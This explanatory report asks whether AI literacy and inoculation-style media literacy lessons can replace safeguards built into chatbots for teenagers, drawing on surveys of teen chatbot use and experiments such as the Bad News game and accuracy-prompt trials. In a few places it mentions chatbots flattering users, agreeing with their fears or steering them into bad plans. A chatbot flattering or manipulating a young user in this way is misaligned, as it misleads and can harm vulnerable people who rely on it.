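# Can teaching young people about AI replace safeguards built into chatbots?

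## Two ways to protect a young person who uses a chatbot

A chatbot is a computer program that answers messages in ordinary language. The best-known ones, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, run on large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text to produce plausible replies. Most American teenagers have used a chatbot, mainly for schoolwork and fun but also for advice about their health and feelings. Some of these conversations carry risks, which adults try to reduce in two ways. Schools and charities teach young people how chatbots work and where they fail, and companies limit what their chatbots do with young users. If teaching worked well enough, the limits would be unnecessary and teenagers could use chatbots without them. Whether teaching can replace the limits matters most for users aged 13 to 17, since 13 is the official minimum age for the popular chatbots.

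### One pupil, two kinds of protection

Maya, an invented 14-year-old, has a chemistry test in the morning. She asks a chatbot to explain moles and then to check her answers. Around eleven at night she starts asking it whether she is going to fail. A little later she writes that she has felt low for weeks and has told nobody. Her situation is ordinary. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) describes a 15-year-old in Texas who, before a test on the same topic, kept asking ChatGPT whether he and his grades would be all right.

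A teacher could have prepared Maya for that evening. AI literacy means knowing how AI systems work and fail, and being able to use, check and refuse them on that basis. With these skills, Maya would know that a chatbot can give a wrong conversion as fluently as a right one, so she would check the method against her textbook. She would also know that the chatbot had no information about tomorrow's test when it reassured her. Media literacy is an older, broader idea that covers the skills of finding, judging and sharing information in any medium. Inoculation, or prebunking, is a teaching technique named after vaccination. The teacher warns people about a kind of manipulation and shows them a weakened, refuted example before they meet the real one. Maya's class might read a short exchange in which a chatbot flatters a user into a bad plan, while the teacher points out the flattery line by line.

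Good lessons of any of these kinds improve discernment, the ability to tell true from false or good advice from bad, rather than making pupils doubt everything more. A pupil over-relies on a chatbot when she accepts a wrong answer and under-relies on it when she rejects a right one. If a lesson leads Maya to reject a correct method because "AI makes things up", it has replaced over-reliance with under-reliance.

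A model-side safeguard is a limit that the company builds into the chatbot or its product. The chatbot might refuse some requests. It might run in a teen mode, which applies different rules when the company knows or thinks the user is under 18 (OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens is an example). When Maya writes that she has felt low for weeks, a crisis response might point her to a helpline, or a parental alert might notify her mother. These safeguards don't depend on what Maya remembers from class or how clearly she is thinking at the time.

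### How many under-18s use chatbots, and for what

*How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17, conducted in September and October 2025. Of those surveyed, 64% used chatbots and about three in ten used them every day. *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), from the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, gives somewhat higher figures, based on a March 2026 survey of 1,204 young people aged 9 to 17. It found that 71% of those aged 13 to 15 and 77% of those aged 16 and 17 had ever used a chatbot. Because "ever used" is a broader measure than "use", the higher figures don't necessarily mean that use has grown.

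The minimum age of 13 does not keep younger children out. In a separate survey of 1,211 young people, 36% of 9-year-olds had used an AI chatbot or companion, according to the group's research arm (Youth AI Safety Institute, *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion*, 2026).

The March survey also has the most complete data on what young people do with AI. Its percentages are based on those who use any kind of AI, including image generators and the AI summaries in search results.

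| Ever used AI for | Ages 9–12 | Ages 13–15 | Ages 16–17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schoolwork or homework | 74% | 91% | 94% |
| Entertainment or fun | 91% | 84% | 91% |
| Making images, videos, stories, music or apps | 74% | 77% | 74% |
| Information or advice about health or body | 42% | 60% | 75% |
| Advice on decisions about the future | 36% | 54% | 64% |
| Practicing conversations or social skills | 35% | 40% | 50% |
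| Discussing feelings or personal problems | 29% | 39% | 48% |

The figure in the last row is much higher than Pew's, where only 12% of teenagers said they had used chatbots for emotional support or advice. The different base explains little of the gap, because 39% of AI users aged 13 to 15 is still about 35% of everyone that age. The wording probably explains more, since a pupil can discuss a personal problem with a chatbot, such as a complaint about a friend, without feeling that she got emotional support. RAND, a nonprofit research organization, found a figure in between, with 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 having asked a chatbot for mental health advice in 2025, according to KPRC's *Nearly 1 in 5 US teens and young adults* (2026), though that sample includes young adults. The figure was 13.1% in a RAND survey a year earlier, according to Powers Health's *Nearly 1 in 5 young people turn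 to AI chatbots* (2026), and 63% of those who sought such advice had told nobody about it.

Between one in eight and one in three teenagers have taken something personal to a chatbot, depending on the definition. Few of them prefer chatbots to people. In the March survey, only 5% of 9- to 17-year-olds would go to a chatbot first about their feelings, though 14% of those who often felt lonely would.

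### Five risks

When Maya uses the chatbot for homework, the most familiar risk is that she will accept wrong answers. In a Common Sense Media survey, only 35% of young people knew that AI cannot tell true things from false ones, and 42% believed that it can. Among those who said they knew "a lot" about how AI works, 37% answered correctly, so a teenager's confidence is a poor guide to who needs teaching. This could matter in practice, since a quarter of teenagers who used AI for schoolwork said they sometimes used an answer as it was, according to *Teens in the AI Era* (2026), a later Common Sense Media survey of 1,017 teenagers.

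Being persuaded is different from getting a fact wrong. A chatbot can move Maya toward an opinion, a purchase or a decision by argument, by flattery or by agreeing with her existing fears. Surveys measure persuasion poorly, because people who have changed their minds often cannot say what changed them. In the RAND study, 92% of those who had sought mental health advice from a chatbot called it somewhat or very helpful, but the researchers warned that this might reflect chatbots' tendency to flatter users.

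Young people can also become emotionally dependent on a chatbot, turning to it so often, or trusting its sympathy so much, that it crowds out people or becomes hard to give up. One in four of the young people who had discussed their feelings with AI told Common Sense Media that it sometimes understood them better than most people do. The group also counted 29% of young AI users as showing at least one sign of dependency, but two of its three questions asked about difficulty doing homework or going a month without AI, which may measure convenience as much as attachment. The Jed Foundation, a suicide-prevention charity, surveyed more than 5,500 students and found worse mental health among those who used AI when distressed, but its research director, Kayla Anderson, told NPR that students already in distress may be more likely to turn to AI.

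The most serious risk is harmful content or a poor response in a crisis. In the March survey, 17% of chatbot users said a chatbot had said or shown them something that was not OK or not meant for their age. Of those, 53% did not tell a trusted adult the last time it happened. Among users who had discussed their feelings with AI, 39% said a chatbot had given them information about where to find mental health support. Many of the rest may never have needed it, but the figure still means that a teenager like Maya cannot count on a referral.

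The last risk is giving away private information. Most young people (71%) correctly said that a chatbot might use what they tell it for training, but only 24% were sure of it. Maya may be harmed by what she types even if the chatbot behaves perfectly.

### What each kind of protection has to do

A lesson can replace a safeguard only if it meets all five of these conditions. First, it must reach the pupil, so Maya's school must offer it and she must be there. Second, it must change her behavior as well as her quiz score, so that she actually opens the textbook. Third, its effect must last. Researchers measure retention, the share of the first effect that remains after a given time, and sometimes add a booster, a short repeat or reminder, to restore what has faded. Fourth, the effect must carry over to chatbots. Psychologists use the term transfer for applying a taught skill to subjects or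 situations that the lesson did not cover. Much of the evidence on media literacy and inoculation comes from news and social media posts, not from conversations with a machine. Fifth, the lesson must still work when Maya is tired and frightened and the chatbot is being kind to her.

A safeguard has fewer conditions to meet, though they are not easier. It must apply to the user, detect the danger and respond well. Many 9-year-olds use products meant for people 13 and over, which suggests that even the first condition is hard to meet. Limits that cover a place have the same weakness. Among teenagers who used AI for schoolwork, Common Sense Media found that 44% had come across a blocked AI tool on a school network or device, and 59% of those had used a personal device instead. A teen mode won't help Maya if the company takes her for an adult. If it does apply, the system must still recognize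 "I've felt low for weeks" as a reason for concern, and then reply in a way that makes her more likely to talk to someone.

### How to read the size of an effect

Studies of lessons usually report results in standard deviations (SDs), a measure of how spread out scores are. Suppose researchers write a 100-point test of how well pupils tell good chatbot advice from bad. They offer a lesson to 1,000 pupils chosen at random from a group of 2,000, and the rest have their usual classes. The pupils who weren't offered the lesson average 60 points with an SD of 15, so about two-thirds of them score between 45 and 75. Those who were offered it average 63. The 3-point gap, divided by 15, is an effect of 0.2 SD.

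Researchers usually call an effect of 0.2 standard deviations (SD) small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, but these labels don't show how many pupils a lesson protects. Suppose that a pupil needs 60 points on a test to recognize a dangerous answer, that scores follow a bell curve, and that half of untaught pupils reach 60. An effect of 0.2 SD would raise that share to about 58%. Protecting eight more pupils in every hundred is a worthwhile gain from a cheap lesson, but 42 would still be exposed. Even an effect of 0.8 SD would leave about 21 in a hundred below 60 points.

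Now suppose that only 600 of the 1,000 pupils attended. The 3-point gap is an intention-to-treat estimate because it compares everyone offered the lesson with everyone not offered it, whether or not they attended. If the absent pupils gained nothing, the 600 who attended must have gained an average of 5 points each (600 × 5 = 3,000 points, or 3 per pupil across all 1,000), an effect of 0.33 SD.

Both numbers are valid. The larger one measures the lesson's effect on pupils who take it, and the smaller one measures the effect of a school offering it. The smaller one matters more for deciding whether lessons can replace safeguards, because the absent pupils use chatbots too. Comparing the 600 directly with the untaught group would be a mistake, because pupils who turn up may be more careful to begin with.

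### What schools teach in 2026

In the United States, what schools teach as AI literacy depends heavily on where a pupil lives. In *Schools are starting to teach AI literacy*, an August report for the Associated Press, Gecker and Bynum (2026) found no single definition of the term and no agreed way to teach it. Thirty-seven states had published guidance for schools. South Carolina had not, so the Charleston County district, with 50,000 students, wrote its own policy with AI for Education, an organization that trains teachers. Student focus groups had shown that pupils used AI everywhere with little guidance.

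At the district's summer training, the instructor asked an AI tool for a map of the world, and it labeled Mali "Mail" and Egypt "Sopth". She recommended the demonstration for any class that trusts these tools too much. The demonstration is vivid, but it works only while the tool still fails at maps, and students can spot errors like these without a lesson. The student course, for middle and high schools, covers errors that are harder to spot, such as when a chatbot helping with a research paper confidently cites made-up studies. It teaches students to verify every fact they get from AI and warns them against sharing personal information, which the company may store, use for training or leak.

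Utah organizes its AI training at the state level. In 2024 it became the first state to create a full-time post for AI in schools. Matt Winters, who holds the post, led training over the past year for more than 7,000 teachers, almost a third of the state's total. The training starts with how AI works, then covers bias, fabricated answers, ethics and privacy. An eight-person team also traveled the state giving more than 150 sessions, funded by a $500,000 grant from a local healthcare provider. That kind of money is not available everywhere, and Gecker and Bynum report concern that pupils in poorer districts will get less. Training teachers is also only one step toward teaching pupils.

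It is hard to tell how many pupils any of this reaches. In March 2026, 58% of those aged 13 to 15 told Common Sense Media that their school or a teacher had communicated with them that school year about how to judge whether AI information is accurate. In the schoolwork survey a few weeks later, 26% of 13- to 17-year-olds said a teacher had ever discussed this in class. The second question was stricter, since a handout or an email home would not count, and it asked teenagers to pick from a list, which tends to produce fewer yeses. A yes to either question does not mean that the pupil had a full lesson.

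Rules came up most often in the schoolwork survey, at 44%, and another 23% said their school banned AI use altogether. Rules about cheating would not help Maya at eleven at night. The Charleston course, as Gecker and Bynum describe it, deals with two of her five risks, wrong answers and private information. For the emotional side, Common Sense Media's free collection for grades 6 to 12 includes a lesson plan on chatbots and friendship.

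## How media literacy and inoculation work, and what they change straight away

The experiments on false news test a lesson under favorable conditions, because participants have just finished it and know they are about to be questioned. A lesson that fails under those conditions is unlikely to help Maya at eleven at night.

### Tips, lateral reading and inoculation

The simplest method is a list of tips, such as a poster or social media post that warns people about false news and tells them what to look for, like sensational wording or odd formatting. Droog, Vermeulen and colleagues (2025), in *Combatting the Misinformation Crisis*, reviewed 80 experiments on media literacy, 22 of which tested general lessons like these. Tips are cheap, and a school can hand them out in a morning, but they don't give people practice with actual falsehoods.

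Lateral reading takes more effort. The reader leaves a page to find out who is behind it instead of studying the page for signs of quality. Suppose Maya lands on a polished site, run by something called a sleep institute, that recommends a supplement to anxious teenagers. She searches for the institute in a new tab, reads what others have written about it and learns that a supplement company owns it. She does this before deciding whether the article is worth reading. *The Potential for Media Literacy to Combat Misinformation* (Anstead, Edwards and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 68 American pupils aged 16 and 17, who became significantly better at lateral reading, weighing evidence and researching claims after lessons in these strategies. The pupils were the right age, but the sample was very small.

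The American psychologist William McGuire developed inoculation in the 1960s as a theory of persuasion. Traberg, Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2022), in *Psychological Inoculation against Misinformation*, call it a "vaccine for brainwash". McGuire used beliefs that his participants had never heard anyone question, such as that people should brush their teeth after every meal. Some participants read arguments supporting the belief, while others read weak arguments against it along with rebuttals. When a strong attack followed, the second group held on to the belief better.

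Modern versions of inoculation keep McGuire's warning, weakened example and refutation. The warning gives people a reason to be on guard, and the example shows them the trick in a form too weak to convince them. In *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, Leder, Schellinger and colleagues (2024) treat the example as essential and don't count a lesson that offers only facts or tips as inoculation. *Inoculating Against Fake News About COVID-19* describes a climate study in which researchers warned participants that some political actors try to mislead the public, then gave them facts and arguments to rebut the false claims. Participants were partly immune to the misinformation when they saw it afterwards.

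An inoculation of that kind protects one belief, and only if the belief was right to begin with. *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation through an Online Game Based on the Inoculation Theory* also criticizes the traditional method for leaving people passive while someone else does the rebutting. Jon Roozenbeek and Sander van der Linden, psychologists who were both at Cambridge at the time, tried to solve both problems by teaching manipulation techniques instead of the facts of one subject. In their browser game Bad News, players produce fake news and try to gain followers without losing credibility. Over about 15 minutes, they use six techniques: impersonation, emotional language, polarization, conspiracy theories, discrediting opponents and trolling. People have played it more than a million times. Go Viral!, a related five-minute game, covers COVID-19 and three techniques.

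Videos are even shorter, at about 90 seconds. A typical one warns viewers about a technique such as scapegoating or presenting a false choice between two options, explains why it misleads, and shows a humorous made-up example. Videos fit into advertising slots, but viewers only watch and don't make choices as they would in a game.

### What the pooled experiments found, and on whom

A meta-analysis combines many experiments to estimate an average effect. In 2012, Jeong, Cho and Hwang found an average effect of 0.37 SD across 51 media literacy interventions, but most research on fake news came later. In *Can Media Literacy Intervention Improve Fake News Credibility Assessment?* (2024), Lu, Hu and colleagues combined 33 studies with 36,256 people and found that lessons improved judgments of fake news by 0.53 SD, with a confidence interval from 0.29 to 0.78. Games worked best, and participants'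 age made no difference.

The largest of these analyses is *Media Literacy Interventions Improve Resilience to Misinformation* (2024), which covers 49 experiments and 81,155 people. The overall effect was 0.60 SD, but it varied widely by outcome. Lessons reduced belief in misinformation by 0.27 SD, improved discernment by 0.76 SD and reduced sharing of misinformation by 1.04 SD. A school that quotes one of these numbers without saying what it measures could badly mislead parents.

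The sharing figure needs the most caution because experimenters usually ask people whether they would share a post, which is easy to answer well just after a lesson on false news. Inoculation on its own also did much worse on this outcome. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, a meta-analysis of 42 studies, found no reliable effect on people's intention to share misinformation, although inoculation lowered the credibility of false items by 0.36 SD and raised that of true items by 0.20 SD.

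Droog and colleagues counted results instead of averaging them, which makes it easier to see what lessons change. They reviewed a different set of articles, published up to the end of 2022.

| What the experiment measured | Improved | No clear change | Got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging false information | 40 | 11 | 0 |
| Judging true information | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Telling true from false | 9 | 2 | 0 |
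| Beliefs about the subject | 10 | 14 | 0 |
| Attitudes to the subject | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| Intentions to act, such as getting vaccinated | 4 | 6 | 0 |

Lessons reliably teach people to identify false claims. They change what people believe about the subject or intend to do much less reliably, perhaps because most lessons aim at detection, and a person can recognize a claim as false and still be drawn to it. The row for true information is worrying because ten of its 19 results got worse.

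Timing and recruitment also limit how well these results apply to teenagers. In 65 of the 80 experiments, researchers measured the outcome immediately after the lesson, so the effects are close to their maximum, before any fading. Researchers ran 65 of the experiments online. Of the 80, 55 used general-population samples and 12 used only students. Almost half took place in North America. A large school trial in the Indian state of Bihar is a rare exception.

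Lu and colleagues found no difference by age in their meta-analysis, which is mildly reassuring, but they could have detected one only if the studies included enough young people. In the analysis of 49 experiments, lessons worked better on college students than on adults from online crowdsourcing sites, and several sessions worked better than one. Both findings give some hope for schools, where pupils attend every week.

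### Better judgment or just more doubt

Suppose a class rates 100 true headlines and 100 false ones from 1 (not at all reliable) to 7 (very reliable), and the researcher counts a rating of 5 or more as belief. The hit rate is the share of true headlines that pupils believe, and the false-alarm rate is the share of false ones they believe. (Some writers instead define a hit as a false headline correctly identified.) The numbers below are invented, and ratings are assumed to follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1.5 points.

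| | Before | After lesson A | After lesson B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating, true headlines | 5.8 | 5.0 | 5.8 |
| Average rating, false headlines | 4.5 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Hit rate | 80% | 62% | 80% |
| False-alarm rate | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| Chance that a true headline outscores a false one | 72% | 72% | 83% |

After either lesson, pupils reject 70 false headlines instead of 50, so a researcher who looked only at false headlines would judge the lessons equally successful. But lesson A lowered pupils' ratings of all headlines by 0.8 points, so they also reject 38 true headlines instead of 20. Lesson B made pupils better at telling true headlines from false ones, and lesson A did not.

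Blanket doubt can leave people worse off, because most of what they read is true. In a hypothetical news feed of 90 true headlines and 10 false ones, pupils would judge 77 correctly before any lesson (72 true and 5 false), 79 after lesson B and 63 after lesson A. The same problem arises with a chatbot that gets nine answers in ten right, and a pupil who had taken lesson A would rely on it too little.

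The last row of the table shows the area under the curve (AUC), a standard measure from signal detection theory. To get the curve, researchers calculate the hit rate and the false-alarm rate at every cut-off on the rating scale, from 2 upward, and plot one against the other. An AUC of 0.5 means guessing and 1.0 means perfect judgment. Researchers separately measure the general tendency to answer "true" or "false".

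### The dispute over inoculation games

Most early studies of Bad News and Go Viral! compared people's average ratings before and after the game, and some left the true headlines out of the main analysis. *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reanalysed the data from five of these papers using AUC. In one experiment, 96 people played Bad News and their AUC rose from 0.73 to 0.75, which could easily be chance. Their tendency to answer "false", on a scale from −1 to +1, rose from 0.07 to 0.24. Both measures barely changed in a comparison group. Across most of the data, players became more suspicious of true and false headlines alike, much like the pupils in lesson A.

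One apparent exception was the first and largest study of Bad News, in which AUC rose from 0.88 to 0.91 among 13,564 players. The researchers took its true headlines from major world events and made up the false ones, so players had little trouble with the true ones from the start. Another was a study of 1,002 Indian adults that showed a gain of 0.45 SD. Everyone saw one set of headlines before the game and a different set after it, and the later set may have been easier.

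In *Re-Examining the Bad News Game*, Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham repeated the Indian design with 150 participants, but showed half of them the headlines in the opposite order, and the gain disappeared. They acknowledge that their sample was too small to rule out a slight improvement. They also list results from other laboratories, including a study in which 353 Canadian undergraduates became more suspicious but not more discerning.

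The only school result in that list comes from 516 Swedish pupils aged 16 to 19, whose AUC rose from 0.87 to 0.91 after they played Bad News in class. Seabrooke and colleagues put the effect at 0.06 SD, which looks low, since a smaller rise in the first Bad News study worked out at 0.17 SD. The gain is small either way, and the study had no comparison group.

The games' developers responded in two ways, the first of which was to improve the games. Leder and colleagues, including Roozenbeek and van der Linden, accepted that games might make players too skeptical of real news and added an exercise at the end. Players rated headlines, and in some versions also named the technique, then learned whether they had been right. Across six experiments with nearly 5,000 people, the exercise improved discernment, mostly because players became better at recognizing real news. In the two laboratory experiments,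 the benefit lasted at least a week. The other four were weaker tests because the researchers could not assign players at random. Seabrooke and colleagues call the gains negligible, and in the largest experiment the effect on discernment, measured by AUC, was only 0.06 SD. But the exercise also had a worthwhile effect on suspicion, which rose less than half as much with it as without it (0.16 against 0.35 SD).

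Their other response was a larger analysis. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025), which van der Linden co-authored, pooled 33 experiments with 37,025 people. It found that games and videos both made people better at telling reliable from unreliable information without making them more suspicious overall. Stafford, an outside commentator, became somewhat more convinced that inoculation works, but noted in *Helping people spot misinformation* that all 33 experiments came from the same extended research group. Adding more experiments would not remove any flaw they shared, such as false headlines with clear but unrealistic signs of being false.

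A test with climate claims offers some support for the developers. *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* reports that an inoculation about accuracy improved people's judgments of false statements against climate action by 0.11 SD and hardly changed their judgments of true statements. People became better at telling true from false without doubting everything, but the gain was tiny.

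Inoculation probably does sharpen judgment a little, especially when people practice on true items and learn from their mistakes. A game that shows players only how liars work seems mainly to make them more wary. A school that uses Bad News should therefore add the feedback exercise and some real news, which takes a few minutes.

### Spotting a trick and judging a claim

The dispute is partly about what counts as a correct answer. If researchers write headlines that use a manipulation technique, such as emotional language, and label them unreliable, a participant who recognizes the technique answers correctly. Outside the laboratory, true stories also use emotional language, and many false ones don't.

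Pennycook, Berinsky and colleagues (2024), in *Inoculation and accuracy prompting increase accuracy discernment in combination but not alone*, measured people's ability to spot manipulation separately from their ability to judge accuracy. In five studies with 7,286 online participants, they used headlines with true and false real-world content and varied whether the wording was emotionally manipulative. Participants who watched an inoculation video about emotional manipulation became better at identifying the technique, but no better at telling true headlines from false ones.

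The researchers then combined the video with an accuracy prompt, a message that draws people's attention to accuracy. Together they improved truth judgments by raising belief in true headlines, but neither was enough alone. The video presumably taught people what manipulation looks like without reminding them to work out what was true. Stephan Lewandowsky, one of the co-authors, also worked on the analysis of 33 experiments, so the finding is unlikely to reflect hostility to inoculation.

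A class on flattery teaches pupils to notice flattery. Maya might recognize that a chatbot is flattering her and still not know whether its chemistry is right, or she might reject a correct answer because it came with a compliment. Teachers who want pupils to judge answers need to have them practice doing so, then tell them which answers were correct.

### Looking outside the page or at clues on it

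Lessons in checking information also differ in where they teach people to look. *Differential Effects of Digital Media Literacy Interventions* compared five short lessons in a preregistered online experiment with 1,336 people. Some participants got general warnings about misinformation or guidance on correcting other people. Others learned to verify content, either by looking for cues within it, such as unusual formatting, or by consulting outside sources through lateral reading and reverse image searches (finding where else a picture has appeared).

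All five lessons improved people's knowledge of digital literacy, so all five would have looked successful on a quiz. But they affected judgment differently. People who learned to look for cues became more skeptical of both true and false news. Those who learned to consult outside sources trusted true news more and believed false news less. People also used the skills more after lessons in verification, especially outside checking, than after warnings or guidance on correcting others.

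Anstead and colleagues review two studies with broadly similar findings, though neither compared the methods directly. In Ukraine, people trained to spot misinformation techniques were more skeptical of all news, true or false, for up to a year. In Spain, 55 people aged 18 to 29 attended a workshop on identifying automated accounts on Twitter. Afterwards they used a wider range of criteria but were slightly less successful at identifying the accounts.

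This is probably because cues are only loosely connected to truth. An honest but sloppy site can be full of spelling mistakes that a careful liar would avoid, so a reader who learns more cues finds more reasons to doubt everything. Searching elsewhere gives the reader new information, which can confirm a claim as well as refute it.

Chatbots offer even fewer cues. There is no amateurish layout to notice and often no author to look up, so lateral reading has to mean checking the claim itself. Maya can check a chemistry answer against her textbook, but she has nothing to look up when the chatbot tells her that she is going to be fine.

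## Whether trained people behave differently

Most experiments on false news asked people to rate headlines or say which ones they would share. But a lesson makes a young person safer only if it changes what they do later, when nobody is asking them questions. Few researchers have measured that later behavior. The largest studies that did, on Facebook and Twitter, found changes ranging from nothing measurable to about 6%.

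### Four outcomes that studies blur

A lesson can change what people know, what they say they would do, what they choose during an experiment, and what they do in ordinary life. Improving one may not change the others.

| Outcome | How researchers measure it | What it would mean for Maya |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge or skill | Quizzes, ratings of headlines | She knows that a chatbot can get a formula wrong |
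| Stated intention | Questions such as "How likely are you to share this?" | She says she would check an important answer |
| Choice in an experiment | A decision with something at stake, such as time or money | In a classroom test, she spends some of her time looking the answer up |
| Conduct in ordinary life | Records of what people post or buy, or their own reports | She opens the textbook the night before the exam |

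Pupils' own reports are the weakest evidence for the last row, because a 13-year-old who has just finished a course on excessive gaming knows which answer her teacher wants and may give it even if it is untrue.

Researchers mostly measure what the lessons teach directly. In *Fostering Media Literacy*, d'Haenens, Vissenberg and colleagues (2025) reviewed 119 studies and sorted 678 measured effects by area of life. More than half (53.7%) concerned media literacy and digital skills. The review has no separate category for how people behave, and even its small group of effects on physical well-being includes attitudes to smoking.

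Of the 290 effects measured in pupils aged 12 to 17, 156 (54%) showed no significant improvement, compared with 43% across all ages. This count can understate the gains in small studies, where real improvements may not reach statistical significance. Still, teenagers often finished a program without a measurable gain in the skills it taught, as in 79 of the 141 results on media literacy and digital skills.

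The average effect that Jeong, Cho and Hwang reported in 2012 combines media knowledge, attitudes, confidence and behavior in one number, which can hide a gap between what people know and what they do. According to d'Haenens and colleagues, the effect was stronger on media-related outcomes than on behavior. Media literacy courses neglect behavior partly on purpose. In *Does Media Education Work?*, the Canadian organization MediaSmarts notes that few media literacy educators still aim mainly to protect pupils, and that most want to teach critical thinking. That is a reasonable goal, but courses with that goal were not designed to replace safeguards.

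What people say they will do only partly predicts what they do. *Exploring Lightweight Interventions at Posting Time to Reduce the Sharing of Misinformation* (2021) cites earlier research in which survey answers about sharing news correlated with what people actually shared. So surveys can help predict which stories will spread, but a lesson that cuts the intention to share by 10% won't necessarily cut sharing by 10%. Tests that require participants to give something up, like the one in the Bihar school trial, are better evidence than survey answers.

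### An inoculation video shown to Twitter users

Jon Roozenbeek, one of the creators of Bad News, and his colleagues tried to observe directly how people behave. For *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour* (Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues, 2025), they bought advertising on Twitter (now X) for a 30-second inoculation video about emotional manipulation. They chose it because it had repeatedly helped people recognize manipulative posts in experiments.

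The researchers began with 4,963 accounts that had posted at least one tweet flagged as misinformation on Birdwatch, Twitter's program that let users annotate misleading posts. They then collected recent followers of these accounts and removed likely bots and very small accounts, which left 967,640. The followers had not necessarily shared misinformation themselves. In September 2021 the researchers assigned 100,000 of these accounts to an inoculation video and another 100,000 to a video about children's learning. A year later they ran a second study with about 648,000 accounts. The two campaigns cost $15,563.

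The researchers predicted that the inoculation group would post and retweet less angry or fearful content and fewer links to unreliable sites. In the first study, that group posted 8,223,724 tweets with links, and 39,055 of them (0.47%) led to sites that the rating service NewsGuard scored as unreliable. The control group posted 8,365,324, of which 39,361 (also 0.47%) led to such sites. The second study found no consistent difference in the emotions people expressed, and the few significant differences were the opposite of what the researchers predicted. A follow-up survey on spotting manipulation had only 68 valid responses and found no improvement.

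Hardly anyone in the sample had seen the video. Advertisers could upload a list of accounts to Twitter, but to protect privacy its system used "fuzzy matching", so only about 30% of the accounts it targeted came from the list. Twitter matched the other 70% automatically. The ads then appeared 245,863 times, or about once for every four accounts in the sample. The researchers multiplied the two shares:

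0.30 × 0.25 = 0.075, or 7.5%

Out of every 1,000 accounts on the list, the ads could reach 300, and about 75 of those could have seen one. This estimate is generous because it treats every appearance of the ad as a different person, and Twitter recorded only 140,892 video views. The researchers also couldn't tell which accounts were among the 75, so they had to compare everyone assigned to one video with everyone assigned to the other.

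With so little exposure, even a very good video's effect would have been hard to detect. Suppose the video cut links to unreliable sites by a fifth among those who saw it. Across the whole group, the cut would be 20% of 7.5%, or 1.5%, and the share of unreliable links would fall from 0.47% to about 0.463%. That is roughly 590 fewer unreliable links out of 39,000, which a few very active accounts could cancel out. The result is therefore compatible with either a useful or a useless video. Roozenbeek and colleagues, who have an interest in the method, decline to call it a "true null", and the arithmetic supports them.

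They also compared the groups over the whole period, two days, one day and a few hours, and significant effects appeared, vanished or changed direction depending on the window. With data this noisy, anyone who chose a window after seeing the results could have reported a benefit or a harm.

Better targeting might not have changed the results much. Roozenbeek and colleagues point out that a video can reduce sharing of unreliable content only among people who share it carelessly instead of out of conviction. Those people must also watch the video, learn from it and, before the lesson fades, come across unreliable content they would otherwise have shared. Each condition excludes more people, and those who remain may be too few to produce a measurable effect.

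### Reminders about accuracy

Accuracy prompts have done a little better in the field. *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads* (Lin, Pennycook and colleagues, 2024) describes two sets of randomized trials in which researchers ran the prompts as ads and tracked what people shared. On Facebook, researchers at Meta, its owner, replaced an average of 3.2 ordinary ads per user over three weeks with tips, short videos or other messages about accuracy. On Twitter, academic researchers showed users almost three accuracy videos a day for at least eight days, rotating 50 versions so people would not start ignoring them.

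| Who and when | Users in the trial | Change in sharing of false or low-quality content |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, all users, first hour after a prompt | 33 million | −1.8% |
| Facebook, those who had shared misinformation the week before, first hour | 6.5% of the above | −2.6% |
| Facebook, over the full three weeks | 33 million | No detectable change |
| Twitter, recent sharers, everyone assigned to see prompts | 75,763 | −3.7% |
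| Twitter, recent sharers who saw at least one prompt | About 60% of those assigned | −6.3% |
| Twitter, people who had not recently shared such content | 81,290 | No detectable change |

The two Twitter figures for recent sharers differ because one covers all users assigned to see an ad and the other covers only those who saw one. About 60% of the assigned users saw an ad, and 3.7 divided by 0.6 is about 6.2, close to the researchers' own estimate.

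In both trials, people kept sharing other posts about as much as before, so the prompts didn't just make them share less overall. But the evidence is weaker than the sample sizes suggest. On Twitter, the prompts didn't significantly change the proportion of people's tweets that were low quality, and the effect disappears when all four Twitter experiments are pooled. On Facebook, the prompts had no detectable cumulative effect over three weeks, during which users saw about one prompt a week. The researchers checked whether users over 65 responded differently, but did not analyze teenagers separately.

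In 20 survey experiments with 26,863 people, Pennycook and Rand's *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach* found that accuracy prompts cut the intention to share false headlines by about 10%. Among people who had recently shared misinformation, actual sharing fell by only a quarter to two-thirds as much. Some of the gap arises because software and site ratings identify misinformation imperfectly, some because people scroll past the ads that carry the prompts, and some because people misjudge what they would do.

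Other messages may work better than accuracy prompts. Gollwitzer, Tump and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a mechanistic understanding of false news sharing*, compared several methods in one experimental design. Warning labels and media literacy tips substantially improved the quality of the news people chose to share. Cues about what other people approve of helped modestly, and accuracy prompts only slightly. The ranking held across ages and political views.

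The researchers also modeled each decision as a gradual build-up of evidence from a starting inclination. Warning labels shifted that inclination toward higher-quality news. Tips took effect later, when people processed the content more carefully and became more cautious before deciding.

Tips did less well on Facebook. Users who saw an image with tips for critical thinking shared 1.0% less misinformation in the next hour, compared with 3.4% less for those who saw a nine-second video, though the difference could be due to chance. Participants in an experiment read the tips they are given, but Facebook users can scroll past them. A warning label has an advantage in both settings because, like a safeguard, it doesn't require readers to remember anything; the platform attaches it to the doubtful item.

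### What teenagers do after a media literacy program

For teenagers, the best evidence on behavior comes from health education, where schools teach media literacy to counter advertising and images that promote drinking, smoking or thinness. According to d'Haenens and colleagues, a review of such programs for adolescents by Vahedi and colleagues (2018), *Are media literacy interventions effective at changing attitudes and intentions*, found that the programs improved media literacy skills and had smaller positive effects on attitudes and intentions. These findings don't show that fewer teenagers smoked or drank.

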